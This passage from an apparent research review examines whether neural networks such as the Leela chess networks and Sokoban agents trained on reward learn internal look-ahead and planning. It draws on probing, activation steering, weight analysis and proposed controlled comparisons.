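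$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to the move. The early and middle layers favor moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers put more weight on protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then changed the preference directly through steering. They estimated the direction in the network's activations that makes the final policy give more weight to the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations the opposite way after layer 13. They chose the size of the shift on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where steering gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

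Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so any push towards aggression should solve some of them. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had got right, and which therefore had no earlier answer to restore. But pushes in random directions helped far less. When the team steered at layer 2 instead, about three quarters of the improvement on the recovered forgotten puzzles appeared only in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 seems to have weakened the late override more than it improved the earlier calculation.

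Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which seems irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place and switching off the feature that detects it had almost the same effect. The researchers attribute the error to too much weight on defence. This evidence comes from only one position, but it involves a different network and method.

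### How the raw policy departs from its teacher

The training targets that Sandmann and colleagues reconstructed show that the search Leela learned from would rarely have made the same mistakes. On forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the search's visits and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The search included the random noise that self-play adds to encourage exploration, and it ran until further visits barely changed the distribution, which took a median of 861 visits.

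The table compares the network's policy with that target using cross-entropy, where lower means closer.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, policy after the second-to-last layer | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy, final policy | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| Puzzles where the earlier policy is closer to the target | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The last layer brings the policy much closer to the search result on solved puzzles, but usually moves the policy further away on forgotten ones. Training would have penalised this move away from the search result, but the positions in the forgotten puzzles most likely never came up. A preference for safe moves may lower the loss on the positions that self-play produces and then carry over to rare positions where that preference is wrong.

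The reconstruction isn't exact, because T82 guided the search, whereas an earlier Leela model guided the searches that produced the real labels. A somewhat different model would change some of the visit shares, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 93.1% and the policy's median of 15.9%.

The raw policy therefore doesn't faithfully reproduce the search it was trained on. This is evidence against the idea that training compressed the whole search into the network. In a tree search, values from the positions ahead can override the network's initial preference. In T82, look-ahead is one of several influences on the policy, and a general preference for safety can outweigh it. The mismatch isn't evidence against copied search, which is a claim only about what caused the look-ahead.

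A very small amount of real search corrects many of these errors. With a budget of 8 positions, the Leela engine solves 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 128 it solves 92.0%. The search succeeds because it plays the move and evaluates the resulting position, where the win is usually much easier to recognise.

Forgotten puzzles are also a reason not to compare networks' look-ahead by the moves they play. Counting only correct answers would record all 8,648 as failures, though the network shows the same internal signs of look-ahead on most of them as on the solved puzzles.

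### Look-ahead or multi-move patterns?

The critic mentioned earlier argues that patterns spanning several moves could produce all of Jenner's results. In the knight-and-rook puzzle, a network could learn that the knight move is often good when the enemy king is on h8 and can't escape to g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. It would also learn exceptions, such as an enemy bishop on d2 that can retreat to h6 and block the check. This network would still need to know whether the rook could use h4, so patching h4 would change its choice even though it never looks ahead. An exception missing from training would distinguish this network from one that looks ahead. If that exception were the bishop's block, the network that looks ahead could discover it, while the one relying on the pattern would play the knight move anyway.

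The critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, since these look unlike positions from games. After checking the solutions with Stockfish, the critic kept 1,895 problems in which White has exactly one winning move. Leela found that move in slightly more than half of them. It solved longer mates somewhat more often than short ones, although longer mates should be harder if it calculates ahead. This is fairly weak evidence because, as the critic also says, composers of short problems probably make the first move especially surprising.

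Leela's value output gave an average winning probability of about 40% in the problems it solved, regardless of the length of the mate, and about 30% in those it didn't. A player who has found a forced mate should be almost sure of winning, so in many of the solved problems Leela seems to have picked the right move without evaluating the position as won.

Jenner replied that this was probably true, but that it reflected the problems more than Leela, because many were so hard that Leela got the first move right partly by luck, since the move looked natural. Jenner's team had used the weaker network to remove such cases. The critic had considered a similar filter, but worried that it would select for positions that are difficult for networks of this kind.

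Sandmann and colleagues later found that in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output is higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move Leela plays. This does not prove that Leela recognises the win in the puzzle position, because the move has already been made in both positions compared, which leaves the network one step less to work out. The proper comparison with the critic's test is the winning probability in the puzzle position itself.

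| Positions | Leela finds the move | Leela misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Composed problems with one winning move | about 40% | about 30% |
| Filtered puzzles from games | 63.0% | 21.6% |

The gap is about 10 points in the composed problems and 41 points in the filtered puzzles. This fits Jenner's reply, since finding the move goes together with a much higher estimate of winning where a lucky guess is unlikely. The support is only moderate, because the missed puzzles in the second row are all forgotten ones, not a random sample of Leela's errors, and because a well-learned pattern could raise both the move's probability and the estimated chance of winning, since the two outputs share the same layers.

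The two sides were also closer than the dispute suggests. Jenner thought most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, and that look-ahead might explain only a little of its strength. But Jenner saw no sharp line between a pattern and an algorithm. A network might learn about a bishop blocking a rook's checkmate on one square, on a whole file, or anywhere on the board, with each version more general than the last. Cruz's results fall somewhere in the middle of this range. The same head serves the third, fifth and seventh moves, which suggests a reusable mechanism, but its importance depends heavily on the pattern of captures.

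The critic proposed an experiment that could show where a network falls on that range. The network would be trained both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, with one tactical theme left out of the mate-prediction data only. It would still learn to choose the right moves for that theme. A network that looks ahead should be able to follow those moves to the mate and predict it, while one that has learned only patterns should fail. Jenner expected success for a narrow theme but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. The critic concluded that settling the question would require either control over the training data across several runs or much more powerful interpretability methods.

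### Labels that include the future moves

Leela's labels contain no continuation. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, by Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), includes a test with labels that also contain the continuation. The researchers trained existing image and video generators to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. After training on three million Lichess puzzles, the image model found the right move in 56.0% of new puzzles, compared with 18.6% for copying the answer from the most similar training position.

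The video model draws up to eight moves, including the opponent's replies, and the board after each one, so its predicted future moves are visible in the frames. The researchers trained it to produce these moves, whereas Jenner's team had to find Leela's future moves inside the network. The video model's training still involved search, because a chess engine, which is a search program, verified the puzzle solutions used as labels and so helped determine which line counts as correct.

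With the same 400,000 puzzles and training budget, a video model that learned the whole line chose the correct first move 24.6% of the time, compared with 21.4% for one that learned only the first move. Razlighi and colleagues studied the reason in a simpler task, in which a model must choose between two corridors that are identical except for a wall in one of them. Walls more than two cells away did not affect the choices of a model that had learned only the first step, but walls up to twelve cells away affected those of a model that had learned to draw the whole route. The improvement came from the training and did not require the model to read its own drawing.

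In the corridor task an exact solver supplied the labels, so even perfect labels can be a poor way to teach look-ahead if they contain only the next step. Search labels like Leela's therefore don't guarantee that a network will learn to look far ahead. These generators differ greatly from Leela, and longer training might have closed the gap. Still, an experimenter could vary whether labels include the continuation separately from whether a search produced them.

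### What a single trained network leaves open

Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, of different sizes and from different stages of the project. Together with the BT4 results, this makes it less likely that T82 is unusual. But these results can't show whether learning from search produces look-ahead, because the Leela networks all belong to a line of engines that learns from search, so that factor doesn't vary.

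Even a complete account of how attention head L12H12 uses a later move to support the present one would not show whether the network's look-ahead was copied from search or emerged without it, because training with or without search results could have favored the same mechanism.

Even if Leela's computation closely resembled tree search, that would not show that Leela needed labels from search to look ahead. It would have had to develop the procedure without seeing the tree, and it might have done the same when learning from reward. Shared mistakes would not show this either. If Leela misjudged the same sacrifices as its teacher, this would confirm only that the labels influenced its moves, which nobody disputes.

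## Planning in Sokoban agents trained on reward alone

The best-studied planners trained without a search program play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The evidence that they plan is in some ways better than the evidence for Leela, because researchers have decoded whole plans as they form, steered agents by changing those plans, and traced part of the mechanism to individual weights. The main dispute is over how much of the planning came from the network's design.

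### Why Sokoban calls for planning

A Sokoban level is a small grid of walls and floor with four boxes and four targets, and the agent has to get every box onto a target. The agent pushes a box one square by walking into it, provided the next square is free. It can't pull boxes or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved, but the agent can keep moving until time runs out after about 120 steps.

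An agent therefore can't test a push by making it and then undoing it. Immediate reward is also an unreliable guide. The agent typically receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and a small penalty for each step. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns +1 immediately but may fill the only target another box can reach.

Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete. On boards of unlimited size, it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so nobody expects a short rule to solve every level. Memorising levels doesn't help much either, because the usual training set, Boxoban, has 900,000 levels and researchers test the agents on different ones.

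### The DRC agent

Most of this research examines the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an agent that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). An LSTM is a recurrent unit that keeps a memory and learns what to add to it and what to erase. In a ConvLSTM, the memory has the same layout as the board, with a list of numbers (32 in the agents described here) for each square. The unit updates each square's numbers based on that square and its eight neighbors, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

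The standard version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times for each move, so the agent goes through nine layers of computation before it acts. Its memory carries over to the next move. A shortcut gives each layer a summary of the whole board. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the return.

Guez and colleagues trained the agent with a policy gradient and a learned value function, using an update similar to the earlier formula for learning from reward. The agent had no model of the rules and was not trained on labels from a search program. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels.

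"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) judges whether an agent plans by how well it copes with unfamiliar situations, learns from limited data and uses extra time. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, the agent's performance fell by only 3.5%. Making the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so the gain must come from further computation on the same position. A simpler LSTM whose memory did not preserve the board's layout did not improve.

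Behavioral tests can't show what the network computes while it waits. They also can't separate copied search from emergent planning, because a network that imitated a good planner closely enough would pass them too. The DRC's training procedure rules out copying, but we have to examine the agent's internals to tell whether it plans.

### Decoding and steering the plans

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, and it solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They looked for separate evidence that the network met each of their three conditions for planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

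To find plans, the researchers first had to guess how the network might represent one. They chose two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode.

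A probe that reads one square's 32 activations and scores five values needs only 160 weights. As a baseline, the researchers trained probes on the raw observation. They scored both kinds with macro F1, which counts the five values equally, so a probe can't do well by answering "never" everywhere. The activation probes did far better than the baseline in all three layers. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input helped the baseline a lot but hardly helped the activation probes. The network therefore seems to store each piece of its plan at the square it concerns.

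The decoded directions usually join into routes from boxes to targets, and the researchers could follow these routes as they changed. In one level, the agent first plans the shortest route, pushing a box down a corridor to the nearest target. But the box would block the corridor, and the agent could never get behind it to push it sideways. A few rounds of computation later, the agent plans a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another, the agent plans to push two boxes to the same target, then redirects the one that has an alternative. Routes also grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at a time.

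The researchers designed these levels by hand and picked the examples, and a route can change without the network having predicted anything. They also measured plan quality over 1,000 episodes in which the agent had to wait for five steps. The decoded plans matched its later behavior increasingly well over the 15 extra runs of the stack. This shows that the agent generally refines its plans, but the evidence that it evaluates them comes more from the hand-picked examples.

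The third condition, acting on the plan, has the strongest support. Bush and colleagues built 400 levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. The two routes were paths for the agent in 200 levels and paths for a box in the other 200. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar size.

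| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers suppressed the short route at every step, so the agent had little choice but to leave it. However, they marked only the start of the long route, and the agent had to fill in the rest. The decoded plans also switched to the long route, which is hard to explain if the probes had only picked up a by-product of the agent's decisions.

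Finally, the team saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. Copies with better-formed plans also gained more from five steps of extra thinking time, and the gain appeared reliably only once the plans were fairly accurate. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that is improving at everything could also produce it. But it fits the steering results, since extra time should help only an agent that has a plan to refine.

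### Other sizes, a ResNet and Mini PacMan

The appendices to the same paper test whether the result depends on this exact agent. A DRC with one layer that runs nine times per move solved 84.9% of unseen levels, and one with nine layers that each run once per move solved 94.2%. The researchers could decode plans from both and steer both agents. The nine-layer version takes more moves to form a plan, as one would expect if it relies on its memory to continue planning across moves.

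The ResNet agent is more informative because it has no memory and passes the board once through 24 blocks with separate weights. Probes for box pushes become more accurate up to about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps up to about the sixteenth, so the network may plan the box pushes before the agent's path. Steering also worked in this agent once the researchers multiplied the vectors by four. They call this evidence preliminary, and the plan is complete by the tenth block in only two of the four levels they illustrate.

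The results in a second game are weaker still. In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The ghosts use a search program to find the agent, but that program supplies no training labels. Probes for the agent's whole future path decoded little. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, but the researchers could not tell exactly what the network represents.

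### The mechanism in the weights

A probe can find a plan without revealing how the network built it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by reading the weights of another DRC(3,3), trained for 2 billion steps. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers at every square, one per channel. They found that individual channels hold parts of the plan. If the channel for pushing a box right has a high value at some square, the agent plans to push a box right from there.

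They classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others the period after that, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Erasing the information that the path channels carried over from the previous move reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

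The network extends its plan using small grids of weights called kernels, which pass activity between neighboring squares. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 6. In a simplified version of the mechanism, the network first marks "push right" at square 1, because a box is there, and at square 5, because a push from there reaches the target. One kernel copies the mark one square forwards and another copies it one square backwards. After one update, squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 carry the mark, and after two, square 3 does too, which completes the path. Other kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue straight.

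Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the same kernels carry these values back along the path. This erases a route that runs into a wall, starting from its far end, and an alternative can take its place. To test this, the researchers collected cases where part of a plan had collapsed just after a neighboring square turned negative, and made the negative value positive. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. Where two routes remain possible, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the stronger one dominates.

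This is better evidence of evaluation than the selected examples because it identifies how a predicted obstacle changes the plan. The evaluation is fairly crude, though. When the researchers started the network with two partial routes, of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. The network normally takes short routes because they connect first, and the path channels don't seem to represent length. The account also doesn't explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

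Taufeeque and colleagues also traced when the suppression between directions appeared in training. They compared the average weight from each direction's channels to themselves, $w_{\text{self}}$, with the average weight to the other directions, $w_{\text{cross}}$:

$$\frac{w_{\text{self}} - w_{\text{cross}}}{|w_{\text{self}}| + |w_{\text{cross}}|}$$

The measure jumped from −1 to +1 at around 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training. The jump records a change of sign and looks more dramatic than it is, because the formula gives exactly +1 whenever the first weight is positive and the second negative, however small they are. The weights were near zero for the first 10 million steps and kept growing long after the jump. The result still shows that this part of the planner was absent at first and that training on reward produced it early. Four more networks trained from different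 random starts developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels, and most also developed the suppression.

Du and Chung (2026) checked the Bush paper's findings in a different way in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. Chung also co-wrote the Bush paper. Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it forms internal plans, without telling them the published results or allowing them web access. The AI agents worked in Station, a simulated research community where they choose their own projects and read each other's papers. Over three runs, they recovered 75.8% of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from the Bush paper. They did best on probing and worse on interventions, and they missed the finding that plans grow from both ends.

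The language models behind Station may have seen the original paper in training, but recall alone probably doesn't explain Station's score, since other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6% to 19%. Station repeated the analysis but not the training, so its result strengthens the evidence that the plans exist without showing how commonly training on reward produces them.

### Did the architecture supply the planner?

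The mechanism in the weights is also the best reason for caution, because the DRC arguably had much of a route-finding algorithm before training. A standard way to find a route on a grid is to mark the goal, then its neighbors, then their neighbors, until the marks reach the start. The DRC is built with a memory slot for every square and a repeated update that reaches the neighboring squares. The network still had to learn what to write in the slots and how to treat walls. Guez and colleagues describe the built-in assumptions as weak and common, but Bush and colleagues acknowledge that the layout makes the DRC particularly well suited to planning on grids with local rules.

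Guez and colleagues' own comparison of architectures, all trained on reward, gives some idea of what the design contributes:

| Network | Design | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Board layout, repeated layers, memory | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | Board layout, separate layers | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | Board layout, separate layers | 25% | 92% |
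| I2A | Simulates moves with a learned model | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Repeated layers and memory, no board layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Built in the shape of a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Built to mirror a planning algorithm | 12% | 56% |

Preserving the board's layout matters, because the flat LSTM repeats its layers as often as the DRC and does much worse. But the two networks that most closely copy a planning algorithm perform worst, so resembling planning isn't enough to explain the DRC's success. Repetition and memory mainly speed up learning, since the ResNet, which has neither, eventually solves nearly as many levels. These results all measure playing strength, and a network could plan and still solve fewer levels.

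*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) later tested memory between moves more cleanly, by training Sokoban agents with and without it and giving both about the same amount of computation per move. With the smallest budget, the best agent with memory had four layers and outscored the best agent without memory, which had eight. With the largest, agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers, while those with memory had levelled off at two to four. A possible reason, based on probes like Bush's, is that a two-layer agent starts with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but catches up over the next few moves.

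A design that can continue unfinished work has an advantage in learning to plan. The DRC is still not a case of copied search, because no search program computed its labels. The objection is to generalizing from the DRC to a network like Leela, which has no memory for carrying unfinished work forward and cannot rerun any of its layers.

### Transformers and looped networks

Less specialised networks provide a fairer test. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on Boxoban. The network applies one block of layers up to 16 times, stopping when its move probabilities settle. Attention lets each square draw on information from any other square, not just its neighbors. The network carries no information from one move to the next.

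The looped network solved about twice as many levels as a transformer with 16 separate blocks, which had 16 times as many parameters. A transformer that applied the block once learned almost nothing. The looped network also beat a DRC(3,3), but the researchers had removed the DRC's memory between moves, one of its main strengths, to make the comparison equal.

One study looked for plans in a Sokoban agent trained on reward alone. It used a solver to find the best solutions to 50,000 unseen levels and trained probes to predict the pushes in them. The solutions were not used to train the agent. The probes' accuracy for the next push rose from 50% after one loop to 75% after sixteen. Over the same loops, accuracy rose from 30% to 45% for the fourth push, but only from 27% to 30% for the sixteenth. Probes on the unprocessed level reached 27% for the next push and 16% for the sixteenth.

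The network thus computes information about distant pushes, and later loops mostly add information about the near future. When it went on to solve the level, it also ran more loops in positions that needed more pushes, from about six to more than ten. This is weaker evidence of planning than Bush's because the probes are larger, they test for the best solution rather than the agent's own intentions, and decoding a push doesn't show that the agent uses it. The design also shares some of the DRC's advantages, since each loop begins with a convolution that mixes nearby inputs.

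In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) removed convolution. Their agents repeat a simple recurrent block several times per decision and can run on tasks without a top-down view of a board. The researchers trained agents to reach nearby goals and tested them on distant ones, including in a box-moving game and a puzzle where pressing a switch also flips its neighbors. The recurrent agents generally did better than ordinary networks, including ResNets with up to five times as many parameters.

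The team also proved that for some tasks, a policy with too little computation can match the best policy on every training problem and still fail on longer ones. This helps explain why repetition would favor general methods over memorised rules. Neither the proof nor the scores show that the agents plan, because a network can use extra computation for other purposes.

Together, these results weaken the architecture objection but don't remove it. Board-shaped memory isn't necessary for good play or for representing future pushes. Repeated computation looks much more important. The main evidence for planning without it is still the preliminary work on Bush's ResNet.

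### Searching by acting and searching before acting

A recent proof seems to establish that a transformer can learn to search from reward. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that explores a hidden tree. At each step it moves down to a child or back up to the parent, and it receives a reward only when it finds the goal at the end of one branch. They proved that policy-gradient training leads a small transformer to depth-first search, in which it follows a branch to its end, backs up if the goal isn't there, and tries the next.

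One attention head tracks the moves the agent has already tried at the current node, and a second detects a failed branch and makes the agent backtrack. The agent never sees an expert's search. It trains on trees one level deep and then two levels deep, after which it succeeds on deeper trees. If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and later rewards count for less, it learns to try those branches first.

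Yang and colleagues made search much easier to learn by fixing most of the attention weights at zero and choosing the order of the training problems. The episode also ends if the agent repeats a move at the same node, which rules out most ways of wandering. Still, the result shows that a transformer can learn a search procedure without a searcher to copy.

This agent searches by moving. It learns that a branch is bad by walking down it, and its past moves are its record of failures. It doesn't represent the nodes it hasn't visited, and it couldn't predict their contents, which are hidden and random. This differs from look-ahead in Leela, which has to work out the consequences of a sacrifice before playing it. A Sokoban agent also has to look ahead, because exploring by pushing boxes would soon make its level unsolvable.

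The DRC lies between these cases. It can spread its planning over several moves, but it refines an internal plan while it waits or walks and doesn't have to try the pushes first. Leela's network has to finish its look-ahead in a single pass. The reward-trained agents closest to it in this respect are Bush's ResNet and Rusch's transformer with 16 separate blocks. The evidence that the ResNet plans is preliminary, and Rusch and colleagues' probing results are for the looped network, not the transformer with separate blocks.

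## Measuring look-ahead the same way in every network

Researchers have studied Leela and the Sokoban agents with similar tools but different tests. Jenner's team probed for a single future move in puzzles that Leela solves, while Bush and colleagues probed for a direction on every square of ordinary levels. Differences between their results could come from the tests as easily as from the networks.

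A controlled comparison gives every arm the same tests. An arm is a group of training runs that differs from the other groups only in the variable under test, such as whether a search computed the labels. The experimenters should choose the positions, measures and criteria for success before training starts. Otherwise they could keep adjusting a probe until one arm looked like a planner.

| Measure | What it detects | What could imitate it | Main control |
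|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for a future move | Information about the move in the activations | A probe that works out the move itself or guesses it from the board | Untrained network, raw input, shuffled labels |
| Patching and steering | A choice that depends on this information | General damage, or a square that matters for another reason | Equally large changes elsewhere or in random directions |
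| Extra internal steps | A choice that improves with more computation | A memory that needs a few steps to settle | The same number of steps on an unrelated position |
| Changed world | A choice that follows new consequences | A learned rule that happens to cover the change | Changes of a kind absent from training, and harmless changes |

### Probes and their baselines

Probes have to be small because a powerful enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input (Hewitt and Liang, 2019, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*).

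Jenner's team used a probe on an untrained network as its baseline, and Bush's team used a probe on the raw input. A comparison between arms needs both baselines, because random layers can scramble the board and make the untrained network too easy to beat.

The third baseline uses false labels. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. The language model had no reason to learn these labels, so the probe had to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of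 only 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the second could have done so largely by memorising.

The false labels have to follow a rule, because if every example had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new examples and every probe would look selective. In chess, the experimenters could assign a random "third-move square" to each square where the first move lands. A probe could then do well only by recognising the first move's landing square and memorising its label.

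*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this type of control to language models, assigning one random label to each position in a chain of reasoning. It adds a stricter control that shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. The chess equivalent would shuffle the real third moves among puzzles whose first move lands on the same square. If a sacrifice on g6 usually leads to a rook move to h4, the shuffled labels preserve that tendency, so a probe can beat this control only by distinguishing between puzzles that start with a move to g6.

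These controls matter most when researchers compare networks. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of their language model were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Similarly, the arm with the higher probe accuracy might only store the present board in a more readable form.

Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probing method that reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is always due to the probe alone. Reporting all three baselines is therefore safer than ranking the arms by a single difference.

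The networks in different arms will also play different moves, so probes trained on each network's own future moves would have different labels. A fair test could use only positions where all the networks play the same line. The experimenters could then repeat the test with a solver's best line as the label. This version could use every position, but it would no longer measure whether a network represents its own future moves.

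### Patching and steering on a common scale

Patching and steering need a control for general damage, usually a change of the same size at another square or in a random direction. A future landing square may also matter in the present position, so an effect there may not come from look-ahead. In the knight-and-rook puzzle, h4 could matter because a piece there would already be blocking the rook. The comparison squares should therefore include some that matter in the present position but that the main line never uses.

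Drops in log odds are also hard to compare between networks. As Sandmann and colleagues note, a move that starts with a low probability has less to lose. One solution is to divide the effect of a patch by the effect of changing the whole board:

$$\text{share} = \frac{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{altered}}}$$

Each $L$ is the log odds of the right move. Suppose one network's log odds are 3 on the original board and −2 on the altered board, and the patch lowers them from 3 to 1. In a second network, they are 1 and −1, and the patch lowers them from 1 to 0. The drop is twice as large in the first network, but the patch accounts for 40% of the total effect there and 50% in the second. This share becomes unstable when the altered board hardly changes the log odds, so the experimenters need to set a minimum beforehand for the denominator, the difference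 between the two boards.

Experimenters should also choose the altered boards without using any of the networks being compared. Jenner's team selected alterations that changed Leela's move, which made sense for studying Leela but would favor Leela in a comparison. Experimenters could instead use a solver to find alterations that make the winning move fail.

Steering strength needs a similar rule. The ResNet agent responded only to vectors four times as large as those that worked on the DRC, so one fixed size for every arm could make a planner look like a non-planner. Experimenters could tune the strength for each network on one set of levels, with the same procedure and range for all, and then measure success on another set.

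### Extra internal steps

The DRC's gain from waiting came from extra computation, but a gain like this isn't always due to planning. A recurrent network starts with an empty memory and may need several steps to fill it before it can play normally.

The experimenters could control for this by running the network for the same number of steps on an unrelated position before showing it the real one. This fills the memory but gives the network no time to work on the problem. They should also compare positions that require a long plan with positions that have an obvious move, since planning should help much more in the first group.

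This test doesn't work on Leela's network, because the network cannot repeat its layers and a second run on the same board produces the same answer. Reading out a policy from an earlier layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did, shows the effect of less computation but not of more. Adding a search program would test that program rather than the network. A comparison that would otherwise include a network like Leela's must therefore omit this measure or use a looped network in every arm.

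### Changed worlds and sophisticated habits

Psychologists' classic test for distinguishing planning from habit in animals is reward devaluation, which Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*. An animal learns that two levers deliver pellets of different flavors. The experimenters then make one flavor unpleasant by pairing it with illness, away from the levers, and let the animal choose between the levers without delivering any pellets. If the animal avoids the lever for the unpleasant flavor, it must be using knowledge of what that lever produces, because it has never had a bad result from pressing it. An animal acting from habit would show no preference. Animals often pass this test early in training but fail it after extensive practice.

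Devaluation gives only one measurement per change. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that gives hundreds of measurements. On each of 201 trials, 17 people chose between options A and B. Option A led to state a 70% of the time and to state b otherwise, while B did the reverse. In each state, the person made another choice that might win money, and the chances of winning drifted over time.

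Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose a person chooses A, unexpectedly arrives in b, and wins. Someone who simply repeats rewarded actions will choose A again, while someone who plans will favor B, because b is now more attractive and B is the better way to reach it. Daw and colleagues found both tendencies. In their fitted model, the median weight was 61% on the habit-like values and 39% on the planned ones.

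Akam and colleagues showed by simulation that an agent could produce the planner's pattern without planning. One of their agents learned a fixed response to each result of the previous trial, such as "after a reward in b, choose B". Another used many past trials to estimate which state was currently more likely to give a reward, and had a fixed response to each estimate. Its behavior looked very much like a planner's, although it never predicted where an action would lead. The researchers could distinguish it from a planner by fitting models to large simulated datasets, but they expected this to be harder with real datasets.

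Scores did little to distinguish planners from other agents. In the original task, a simple habit-like agent won on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%. Akam and colleagues then simplified the task so that good choices won more often. The planner's win rate rose to 64.9% and the simple agent's to 59.4%, but the sophisticated agent did about as well as the planner.

The dispute over multi-move patterns in chess involves the same difficulty. Akam and colleagues suggested occasionally reversing the transitions, so that A leads mostly to b. The fixed responses then stop working, while a planner that relearns the transitions can adapt. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports experiments with such a task. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also uses reversals, but signals each one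 with an explicit cue.

The cue matters for game-playing networks because researchers normally test them with fixed weights. This gives the networks little opportunity to learn a new rule, so the change must be visible in their input. In Sokoban, experimenters can make a visible change by moving a wall. They can build pairs of levels that differ by one distant wall, which makes the usual first push fail in only one of the two levels. They would also need harmless changes, such as moving a wall in an unused corner. A network that also switches its route after harmless changes is probably just reacting to an unfamiliar level.

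A moved wall can still fit a learned pattern, since training levels contain walls in many places. Changing a rule is a stricter test. For example, networks in every arm could learn that no piece may land on a marked square, but only from positions where the marker affects the next move. The test positions would put the marker where it affects a move two turns later. In the knight-and-rook puzzle, marking h4 would prevent the checkmate and make the knight sacrifice a mistake. A network that looks ahead could combine the new rule with the tactic and avoid this mistake, while one that had learned only the familiar tactic would still sacrifice the knight.

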